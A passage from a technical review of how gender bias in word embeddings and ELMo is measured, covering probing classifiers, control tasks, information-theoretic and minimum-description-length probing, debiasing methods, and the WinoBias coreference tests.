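Another possible explanation is that the training words, or the sentences they came from, changed from run to run. A different set of 1,000 training vectors shifts the whole boundary, and many test words can change sides together. The formula doesn't allow for that, because it assumes each test word is right or wrong independently of the others. Related test words, such as "diet" and "diets", also tend to be right or wrong together, so 4,000 words provide less evidence than 4,000 independent ones would.

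### The follow-up study

The same three researchers repeated the experiment on more text in *Extensive study on the underlying gender bias in contextualized word embeddings* (2020), published in *Neural Computing and Applications*. Basta's doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing* (2022), covers this study and gives results for four English corpora: TEDx talks, news from WMT13, medical text from PubMed and proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl). It also gives the word counts that the 2019 paper lacks.

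The last column below applies the previous section's calculation to these counts, assuming the SVM was trained on 1,000 of the words found and tested on the rest.

| Corpus | Listed words found, of 5,000 | SVM accuracy, ELMo's top layer | Gap between best and worst of ten runs | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEDx | 3,637 | 87.1% | 2 points | 2.0 |
| WMT13 news | 3,447 | 83.0% | 2 points | 2.3 |
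| PubMed | 2,223 | 85.2% | 3 points | 3.1 |
| Europarl | 3,923 | 86.0% | 2 points | 2.0 |

In the text, Basta still describes a test on 4,000 words, which the counts rule out. Given those counts, chance alone explains the gaps well. With all three of ELMo's layers joined, accuracy was between 84.9% and 87.3% and the gaps were two to four points, on average a little more than chance would produce. Changing the sentences and the training words therefore seems to have made little difference here, which leaves the 5.1 points from 2019 unexplained. One or two odd runs could account for them, but the 2019 paper gives only the lowest, highest and mean scores.

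Accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% on talks, news, medicine and politics, so the 2019 result was not specific to one corpus. However, the missing words change the baseline. Only 42% of the words found in the WMT13 news were female, so a program that labeled every word male would have scored 58% instead of 50%.

The other measures were less steady. With the same model, direct bias was 0.021 on PubMed and 0.05 on Europarl, more than twice as high. Part of the difference may arise because the study averages over sentences instead of occupations, which gives common occupations more weight. "Citizen", which is on the occupation list, occurs 2,408 times in Europarl, where the average covers 19,821 sentences. The k-means match on PubMed varied by 22 points from run to run.

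The neighbour correlation ranged from 0.16 on TEDx to 1 on PubMed. The PubMed score is an artefact, because the method looks for each occupation's 100 nearest neighbours and PubMed contained only 68 of the listed occupations. Every occupation therefore had all the others as neighbours, whatever the vectors were. The WMT13 news, where the correlation was 0.97, contained 114 occupations, so each one's neighbours included nearly all the others. Basta advises against the measure when a corpus has few occupations. The study also used only the 100 most female and 100 most male occupations, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation. If the 2019 experiment used the same settings, its correlation of 0.89, the strongest evidence that ELMo amplifies bias, may also be inflated.

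The researchers also tested Spanish, where nouns have grammatical gender. They took one list of words from the extremes of a grammatical gender direction in a Spanish word2vec table, and another from the extremes of a "semantic" direction with the grammatical part subtracted. The SVM scored 99.05% on the grammatical list and 94.25% on the semantic one, both well above the English results. But when they used a linear method to find a grammatical gender direction in ELMo from ordinary Spanish nouns, its accuracy was only between 45% and 65%. The methods differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that testing only extreme words can raise a score substantially.

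Basta accepts that word groupings by grammatical gender do not always indicate bias. The same caution applies to the direct bias of Spanish occupations, which was 0.12 for the female forms and 0.06 for the male forms. Basta reads this as more bias in the female forms, but "enfermera" means a female nurse, so its vector should lean female.

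## The case that accuracy shows only recoverable information

The SVM that classified ELMo's vectors could draw on both the information in those vectors and the 1,000 labelled words in its own training set. Researchers who study probes have warned since at least 2018 that accuracy alone doesn't separate the two. On their view, a score of 86% shows that this kind of probe, given this many examples, can recover these labels from these vectors. Anyone who wants to say that ELMo learned a bias still has to show how much of that accuracy is due to ELMo rather than to the SVM's training.

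### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang raised the problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which was published in the same year as the two gender papers and also used ELMo. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. Probes on ELMo's vectors were about 97% accurate. This accuracy could mean that the vectors encode parts of speech, or that the probe learned the task from its 39,832 training sentences.

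To tell these apart, they built a control task:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "captain" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on new sentences.

The control task gives each word a random tag, which ELMo can't have learned from its training text. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word each vector belongs to and memorising that word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

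| Probe on ELMo's first LSTM layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Almost all it gained from its extra flexibility was an ability to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and nearly quadrupled the selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help.

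The flexible probe also tended to tag the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, where the linear probe correctly chose a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the flexible probe had picked up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then combined them into a distinction that ELMo may not make. If they are right, a flexible probe can build a category from separate features. An RBF-kernel SVM is also flexible, so it could build the category "male word" in the same way.

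They then compared ELMo's layers and found that the linear probe was more accurate on the first LSTM layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from vectors that make individual words easier to identify. When they put an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's spelling-based vectors, the linear probe still reached 96.3%, so 97% accuracy alone is very weak evidence of what ELMo learned from context.

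Control tasks are still standard. Barez and colleagues include them in their 2026 survey, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports control probes that stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-way task where the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate. A gap that large makes it hard to argue that the accuracy came entirely from the probe's own ability to learn the task.

### Information that was in the sentence already

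Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that Hewitt and Liang had posed a false choice. They defined the goal of probing as estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the label and R is the vector. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can only underestimate this quantity, and a better probe underestimates it less. They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this definition there is "no difference" between learning the task and finding the information.

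Their next step undermines probing more generally. BERT and ELMo compute their vectors from the sentence alone, and no computation can add information about a label that is missing from its input. The vectors therefore hold no more information about the label than the sentence does. They also hold no less, because two different sentences will practically never produce the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. We would therefore learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. *Before the Choice* (2026) accepts this premise and looks instead at how a model organises information that its input already contained.

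For the gender test, the argument is even simpler. Each word on Gonen and Goldberg's list has one label, so anybody who knows the word and has the list knows the label. With equal numbers of male and female words, H(T) is 1 bit, and the word alone supplies all of it. So would a table that gave every word a random vector, since the vector would still identify the word. The SVM recovers less than that. If its errors fall equally on both genders, an accuracy of 85.56% amounts to

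1 + 0.8556 log₂ 0.8556 + 0.1444 log₂ 0.1444 ≈ 0.40 bits.

It is therefore not a discovery that ELMo's vectors contain information about the labels. But an SVM trained on random vectors for 1,000 words would get about half of the other 4,000 right, whereas a probe trained on ELMo's vectors for some words can learn a rule and apply it to the rest. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction. They think probing research should focus on it, but concede that they have no precise definition of it.

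Gonen and Goldberg's argument still holds reasonably well after this concession. Their imagined résumé program would also have to learn from a limited number of examples, so it matters how easily a classifier can extract gender. But the recoverability argument does rule out inferring that the model added gender information from the fact that a probe found it.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that a probe can underestimate the information in an embedding. They compared BERT with fastText, a static embedding, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In English, a probe on fastText left 0.39 of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on BERT left 0.23. In Turkish, the BERT probe left more uncertainty than the fastText probe (0.36 bits against 0.23). By their theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information as a static embedding's, so the Turkish BERT probe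 must have failed to extract some of it.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. A control task gives each word one fixed tag, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best possible probe for such a task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Choosing probes for high selectivity then favours those that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people memorise a great deal when they learn a language.

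Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, also found that accuracy on random tags depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. They ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. With the random copy, a neural-network probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and a linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. Training had evidently made words easier to identify from their vectors, so selectivity partly measures the model.

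### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version they call online coding, she sends a small first batch at full price. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and a first batch of t₁ items, the total cost is

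L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i + 1 | their vectors),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident mistake is expensive. If the pattern is simple, the probe finds it early and most of the labels are cheap.

They applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's spelling-based vectors, the description length was shorter for the real tags than for the random ones (173 kilobits against 302), even though a neural network with two hidden layers predicted the random tags more accurately (96.3% against 93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo encodes random tags better than grammar. On the first LSTM layer, the description lengths were 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on the spelling-based vectors,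 accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method.

The 2019 papers don't report enough to calculate a description length for implicit gender, because both trained the SVM with only one training set size. An SVM that reached 86% accuracy after training on 50 words would be much better evidence of an orderly pattern than one that needed all 1,000.

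### What a word-disjoint split rules out

Most of this debate concerns memorising, and the gender experiments had a defence against that. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) gives an idea of how well the defence works. It probed a Czech-to-English translation network for parts of speech, training the probe on half of the training sentences. It then compared the probe's accuracy on words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other half.

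| Linear probe, training sentences | Static vectors: seen words | Static vectors: unseen words | Contextual vectors: seen words | Contextual vectors: unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 82.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 95.9% |

With static vectors and little training data, memorising raised accuracy by 24 points. With contextual vectors it never added more than 5 points, even for a neural network, and for the linear probe the gain eventually vanished. A word's contextual vector changes from sentence to sentence, which makes the word harder to recognise.

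Gonen and Goldberg tested their SVM only on unseen words, so no such gap could inflate their result. Contextual vectors are usually hard to split cleanly because the training and test sentences share so many words. Basta and colleagues addressed this by keeping only one word's vector from each sentence. A small leak remains because a test word's sentence might also contain a training word. In "the captain thanked the nanny", ELMo's vector for "captain" depends partly on "nanny".

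A control task like Hewitt and Liang's adds little when the training and test sets share no words, because a probe cannot use a memorised answer for a word it has never seen. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a language model's internal vectors to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". They left out control tasks for this reason.

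If a researcher assigned "male" and "female" to the 5,000 words at random, an SVM with any kernel would get about 50% of the unseen words right. The selectivity of the ELMo result would then be about 35.6 points (85.56 − 50), which is just the accuracy minus a constant. Selectivity can also be misleading. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports control probes that did worse on unseen word sequences than a constant guess. Their scores were negative, so subtracting them gave a selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

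Purely random labels would also miss the overlap between "diet" and "diets", because each word would usually get its label independently. A control catches a shortcut only if its labels follow that shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave all vectors from the same position the same random label. The equivalent here would give "diet" and "diets" the same label. The section on checks that tell the explanations apart covers such designs.

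### What training and test words still share

A word-disjoint split doesn't stop a probe from using a property that training and test words share, most obviously topic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of male-labelled words and 15% of female-labelled words come from writing about sport and war, and that there are equally many of each. A probe that detected only these topics, and predicted "male" when it found them and "female" otherwise, would correctly label 80% of the male words and 85% of the female ones. Its accuracy on unseen words would be 82.5%, not far below the ELMo result.

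Probes can fit something other than the property they are meant to detect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that simple probes meant to detect whether a statement is true often fit themselves to a topic such as geography. The most thorough recent test is in Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which begins with an arithmetic example. Let T be 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and let N be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives female surgeons a score of 1 and male nurses 0.5, so it still ranks every surgeon above every nurse. Both probes are perfect by the usual measure, even though the second adds half a point to every man's score.

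Klein then trained 70 probes of several standard types to tell surgeons from nurses in online biographies, using vectors from different layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the natural proportions in the biographies. The accuracy of 65 probes was statistically equivalent to the best. Klein had a language model rewrite each test biography to change only the person's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For each of those 65 probes, this moved the average score by between 9% and 42% of the distance between nurses and surgeons. When Klein trained probes on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the net shift mostly disappeared.

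Klein's other experiments suggest that the probe's training data is the cause. Whether a product reviewer writes "I" or "my" is almost unrelated to whether the review is negative. But when Klein picked training reviews so that the two went together, probes for negative sentiment started to respond to the first person as well, even though the language model was the same.

The 2019 tests reverse the roles, with gender as the target and occupation or topic as the confound. The SVM was trained on the most male and most female words in the vocabulary, which are likely to differ in topic too. Klein studied linear probes on whole texts, so the percentages don't carry over to single words, but the same reasoning applies. Accuracy doesn't show how much of the SVM's answer depends on gender and how much on a topic such as sport.

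Treating the sports topic as itself a stereotype works for "rookie", but not for words such as "softball", a sport associated with women. A probe that has only learned to detect sport will call "softball" male. Klein used similar mismatches, female surgeons and male nurses, to choose among probes. Choosing probes this way cut the shift due to gender in Qwen from 22% to 13% with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither 2019 paper reports accuracy on mismatched words separately.

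### Straight and curved boundaries

An SVM with an RBF kernel can pick up patterns that a linear classifier can't, because its boundary can curve. Suppose that two male words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two female words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear classifier computes w·x + b and labels a word male if the result is positive. Within each pair, the w·x terms cancel, so the two results add up to 2b. This sum would have to be positive for the male words and negative for the female words, so no straight line can separate them. The average male vector and the average female vector are both (0, 0), so the difference between them gives no gender direction to remove.

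An RBF-kernel SVM has no trouble with this. By symmetry all four words get the same weight α, and b is 0. The squared distance from (1, 1) to the other male word is 8, and to each female word it is 4, so the sum inside the SVM's formula is

α(1 + e^(−8γ) − 2e^(−4γ)) = α(1 − e^(−4γ))²,

which is positive for every γ. The other three words come out right in the same way.

Whether the SVM of 2019 made any use of this ability depends on γ. For vectors of length 1, K(x, z) = e^(−2γ) · e^(2γx·z), and when γ is small the second factor is approximately 1 + 2γx·z. The weights of the male and female training words add up to the same total, so the 1 cancels out of the SVM's sum, leaving

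f(x) ≈ sign(2γe^(−2γ) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b).

When vectors have length 1 and γ is small, an RBF kernel is approximately linear, so the SVM's boundary is nearly straight. With 300 coordinates, a common default is γ = 1/300, which makes the approximation off by about 0.00002 at most. Gonen and Goldberg don't report their γ, so their kernel SVM may have been effectively linear. We can't assume the same for ELMo, because its vectors can be much longer than 1.

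Vargas and Cotterell approached the question by trying to remove gender bias from word vectors. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they started from the differences within pairs such as "she" and "he". A kernel implicitly places the word vectors in a much larger space, where a straight line can correspond to a curve in the original one. They found the main gender component in that space and subtracted its contribution from the similarity between each pair of words. Then they repeated Gonen and Goldberg's 5,000-word SVM test.

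| Kernel used to remove the gender component | SVM accuracy, word2vec | SVM accuracy, GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Linear | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| RBF | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Sigmoid | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Laplace | 72.0% | 91.4% |

Nonlinear bias removal was no better than linear removal, and it was much worse with the Laplace kernel on GloVe. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word embeddings.

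Vargas and Cotterell's 70.2% for linear removal is well below the 88.88% that Gonen and Goldberg found for hard debiasing, and the reason isn't clear. Vargas and Cotterell neutralised every word, including "she" and "he", but both methods neutralise words like "receptionist". They don't mention removing explicitly gendered words from the 5,000, which might account for some of the difference. The rows of their table are easier to compare with each other than with Gonen and Goldberg's results.

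Every method in the table learned about gender from pairs of explicitly gendered words, so the results suggest only that the difference between words like "she" and "he" is close to a straight line. The 70% accuracy that remains after removing that line indicates that "receptionist", "sassy" and "diets" differ from "captain", "burly" and "rookie" in other ways too.

### Removing one boundary after another

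Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned about gender from the implicitly gendered words themselves. The group included both Gonen and Goldberg. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender and then deletes whatever the classifier used. If the classifier relies on a single direction w, each vector x becomes

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.

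The component of x′ along w is zero, so that classifier now gives every word the same output. A new classifier trained on the new vectors may still predict gender from another direction, so the method removes that direction too and repeats the process until linear classifiers can no longer predict gender.

They applied 35 rounds of this to GloVe vectors, using the 7,500 most male words, the 7,500 most female words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear SVM's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. A neural network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time. According to a footnote, an RBF-kernel SVM, the probe from Gonen and Goldberg's paper, did no better than chance.

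So three probes gave very different results on the same vectors. The neural network's success shows that much gender information remained in a non-linear form, and an RBF kernel can in principle detect non-linear patterns. A small γ would explain why the SVM didn't detect this one, since the SVM would then have been nearly linear and the method had removed everything a linear classifier could use. Another possible reason is that the RBF kernel adds up differences over all the coordinates, so when a pattern is confined to a few, variation in the others can obscure it, whereas a neural network can learn which coordinates to ignore.

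Ravfogel and colleagues also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones. A linear classifier was still 80.7% accurate after they removed ten directions given by pairs such as "she" and "he", but only 54.4% accurate after ten rounds of their own method. Much of the gender information that survives hard debiasing is therefore linear, and lies in directions that the gendered pairs don't capture. This fits Vargas and Cotterell's finding that nonlinear debiasing didn't help.

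They inferred from this that gender takes up dozens or even hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) casts doubt on that count. Its method removes only one direction, the one between the average vectors of the two groups, yet it protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method and disturbed the other relations between words less. The number of rounds a method needs evidently depends on how it chooses its directions, so it is a poor guide to how many directions gender takes up.

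After 35 rounds, the correlation between an occupation's original projection score and the gender of its neighbours had fallen only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may count as male by this measure only because it is still close to other scientific occupations that used to lean male. But someone who had run only the RBF-kernel SVM would have reported that the gender information was gone. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result from a linear probe weak evidence that information is absent, and here the same was true of a kernel probe.

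## The case that bias must be shown in what a model does

Some researchers would not call ELMo biased even if a classifier could easily extract implicit gender from its vectors, because a program that receives the vectors may not use that information. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, describe a bias found only inside a model as "only theoretically harmful" until a concrete task shows its effect. They distinguish internal measures, such as a probe's accuracy, from downstream measures, which compare how well a finished system performs for different groups of people.

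### The pronoun test

The main example comes from coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", "she" refers to the secretary. According to the American labor statistics they used, 95% of secretaries and 20% of developers are women, so the sentence is pro-stereotypical. Changing "she" to "he" makes it anti-stereotypical, but the pronoun still refers to the secretary. A system that ignored gender would do equally well on both versions.

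The same group then tested a system that uses ELMo in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The system, from *Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference* (Lee, He and Zettlemoyer, 2018), feeds GloVe and ELMo vectors into its own LSTM layers, then scores each earlier phrase as a possible match for the pronoun. These layers learn from OntoNotes, a collection of English texts in which people marked the correct links.

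In OntoNotes, over 80% of the people and characters referred to with gendered pronouns are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to include a job title. To correct this imbalance, Zhao and colleagues made a copy of OntoNotes with the genders swapped. They replaced names with placeholders and used rules to change gendered words, such as "she" to "he" and "Mr." to "Mrs.", then retrained the coreference system on the original and the copy together.

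The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the correct links it finds. The first three columns of scores cover sentences where only the meaning can determine the correct link, and the last covers sentences where grammar also helps.

| Vectors and training data | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap | Gap where grammar helps |
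|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original data | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| GloVe and ELMo, original data | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo, swapped data added | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Retraining raised the system's average score on the test only from 64.3 to 65.4, because the system lost 13.2 points on the pro-stereotypical sentences and gained 15.4 on the others. Before retraining, it had evidently been getting many of the pro-stereotypical sentences right by following the stereotype.

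Zhao and colleagues conclude that ELMo passes its bias on to the coreference system. In their introduction, they say the system's disparity is nearly 30% greater than that of a similar GloVe system, but the disparities are 29.6 with ELMo and 26.6 with GloVe, a difference of only 11%. In sentences where grammar helps resolve the pronoun, adding ELMo roughly halved the disparity.

An invented scoring rule shows how retraining can remove the gap without touching the vectors. Let a phrase's score be m + βpg, where

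- m is the evidence from meaning, 0.5 for "secretary" and 0 for "developer";
- p is the pronoun's gender, +1 for "he" and −1 for "she";
- g is the gender association in the occupation's vector, −0.9 for "secretary" and +0.8 for "developer";
- β is a weight that the coreference system learns.

With β = 0.6 and "she", "secretary" scores 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 and "developer" scores −0.48, so the system correctly picks "secretary". With "he", "secretary" scores 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04 and "developer" scores 0.48, so it wrongly picks "developer". In the swapped data, every "he" linked to a developer has a matching "she" linked to a developer, so g no longer helps to predict the answer and training pushes β towards 0. With β = 0, the system picks "secretary" for both pronouns. A probe could recover g perfectly whether β is 0.6 or 0.

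### Whether ELMo itself changed

This argument works only if retraining left ELMo unchanged. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues state that they froze it, although Lee and colleagues describe its vectors as an input to the LSTMs. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, used the same system and the same kind of gender swapping, and does report that the contextual embeddings were "left unaltered in all cases". Adding swapped data cut the system's WinoBias gap from 29.0 to 8.0. Also replacing GloVe with hard-debiased GloVe cut it to 2.1.

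Her results also suggest that swapped data alone did not produce the gap of 1.0. The 2019 paper's scores for GloVe with swapped data (63.9 and 62.8) are identical to the 2018 paper's scores for a system that used both swapped data and debiased GloVe vectors. The ELMo system with the 1.0 gap probably used both too. The gap of 8.0 is therefore a better estimate of the effect of retraining alone, and it is still a reduction of almost three quarters.

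The 2019 SVM's score depends only on ELMo's vectors and the labels. If ELMo stayed the same, the SVM would have scored about 86% whether the coreference gap was 29 points or 2. Nobody has to run the probe again to know this. (A system can learn its own weighting of ELMo's three layers, which would change the mixture it uses but not the layers.)

Orgad and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They froze RoBERTa and trained only a single layer on top to predict people's occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies. They then repeated this after discarding biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. The sum of these gaps fell from 3.09 to 1.62, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and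 its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.16. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. RoBERTa's vectors were the same throughout, so the whole change came from the top layer.

ELMo and RoBERTa may still have contributed to the original gaps, since a system can only reproduce a stereotype if its inputs distinguish the occupations by gender. But in Zhao and colleagues' system, GloVe also supplied that information. When they neutralized GloVe without using swapped data, the gap roughly halved.

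They also tried to neutralize ELMo by running each test sentence and its gender-swapped version through the model and averaging the vectors. Together with the change to GloVe, this brought the gap to 11.1 points. But averaging removes only the gender that comes from context. Suppose ELMo's vector for "developer" is o + c in a sentence with "he" and o − c in the same sentence with "she". The average is o, which doesn't depend on the pronoun but still contains whatever gender the word "developer" has by itself. Zhao and colleagues had found both kinds of gender in ELMo's vectors. One principal component separated male from female contexts, and another separated words like "lawyer" and "developer" from words like "cashier" and "nurse". Implicit gender could therefore account for some of the remaining gap.

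### The same SVM test beside a downstream test

Dawkins's study is especially useful because she ran both Gonen and Goldberg's RBF-kernel SVM test and a coreference test on the same five versions of GloVe. For the coreference test, she put each version into the coreference system and used sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". "They" always refers to the person mentioned second. This sentence is pro-stereotypical because nurses are mostly women and people more often describe women by their looks. The anti-stereotypical sentence swaps the nurse and the doctor. A performance gap between the two kinds of sentence can only come from implicit gender or some other difference between the occupations.

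| Version of GloVe | SVM accuracy | Gap, original data | Gap, swapped data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard-debiased | 94.6% | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe, reserved coordinate dropped | 99.4% | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 96.0% | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 74.8% | 22.4 | 8.3 |

RAN (Repulse-Attract-Neutralize) is a debiasing method that pushes apart neutral words that are close mostly because of gender. The 74.8% accuracy for nullspace projection conflicts with a footnote in *Null It Out*, where an RBF-kernel SVM does no better than chance. Different settings, such as the kernel parameter γ, might explain the discrepancy.

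On the original training data, the gap was largest for the vectors from which the SVM could recover the least gender information. The SVM recovered nearly all of it from GN-GloVe, which had a gap of 18.3 or 2.4 depending on the training data. Dawkins concludes that researchers don't yet know why they should reduce this kind of recoverability, though she allows that the right downstream test may not exist yet.

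The table is limited evidence because ELMo was part of the system in every row, which gave the system another source of gender information regardless of changes to GloVe. Dawkins also lists one result per combination, and the jump from 14.3 to 27.0 for hard-debiased vectors has no obvious explanation, which suggests that the gaps are noisy. Earlier results she compiled from a coreference system without ELMo avoid the first problem. On WinoBias, the gap was 30.2 with ordinary GloVe and 0.4 with RAN, even though the SVM could still recover gender from RAN's vectors 96% of the time.

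### Whether internal and downstream measures move together

A probe score could be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't determine downstream bias. To test this, researchers have measured both in many models and checked whether they correlate.

The largest of these studies, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), covers hundreds of models. It measures internal bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares average cosine similarities between word vectors, for example to check whether male words are closer than female words to "salary" and "office" and further from "home" and "children". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then made some less biased and others more biased. They did this either by removing up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that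 fit or went against a stereotype, or by moving finished vectors together or apart. They then froze each set of vectors and trained a coreference or hate-speech detection system on it.

They found no correlation between WEAT and downstream bias that held across tasks, languages and types of vector. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, which did not appear with fastText. For English hate speech, one downstream measure was the gap between the shares of hateful posts detected when the targets were men and when they were women. WEAT correlated positively with this gap when they had edited the vectors and negatively when they had edited the text. For Spanish, they found no positive correlation in the overall results.

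Part of the trouble was that the measures did not match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the downstream tests. The correlation with WinoBias became moderate to high, but there was still little or no correlation with hate speech. Even when vectors had a WEAT score of zero, the coreference gap was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

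WEAT, like direct bias, averages cosines, so its failures may not apply to an SVM. Orgad and colleagues came closer to the 2019 test by training a probe to predict gender and measuring how far it could compress the gender labels, using Voita and Titov's online coding. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on several versions of the training data, with ten random starts for each.

For coreference, compression accounted for 82% of the variance in the WinoBias gap (R² = 0.821), while a contextual version of WEAT accounted for 25%. For occupation prediction, the R² for compression ranged from 0.001 to 0.353, depending on the downstream measure.

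The R² of 0.821 mostly shows that adding gender-swapped data lowered both compression and the gap. The models fell into two groups. Those trained without swapped data had an average compression of 1.98 or 2.07 and a gap of 6.6 or 7.3, while those trained with it had an average compression of 1.50 or 1.54 and a gap of 2.3 or 2.4. Going by the reported averages and spreads, two such groups would give an R² of about 0.77 even if compression and the gap were unrelated within each group.

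The text used for the probe also matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated one of Orgad and colleagues' analyses but ran the probe on WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data, and the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). This weakens the 2019 ELMo result as evidence of bias, because it relies on a general word list and a news corpus that belong to no particular task.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five different language models instead of variants of one. Some internal measures correlated strongly with bias on the occupation task and others less so, but with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. By August 2026, according to the literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers were increasingly treating bias as "a family of context-dependent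 measurements".

Downstream measures depend on context too, which is a problem for the view that behaviour can settle whether a model is biased. One of the coreference systems that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 had a 21.3-point gap on WinoBias, but swapping all the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text lowered its score only from 66.4 to 65.9. WinoBias sentences contain few other clues, so the system relied on gender. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can pass their test and still be biased.

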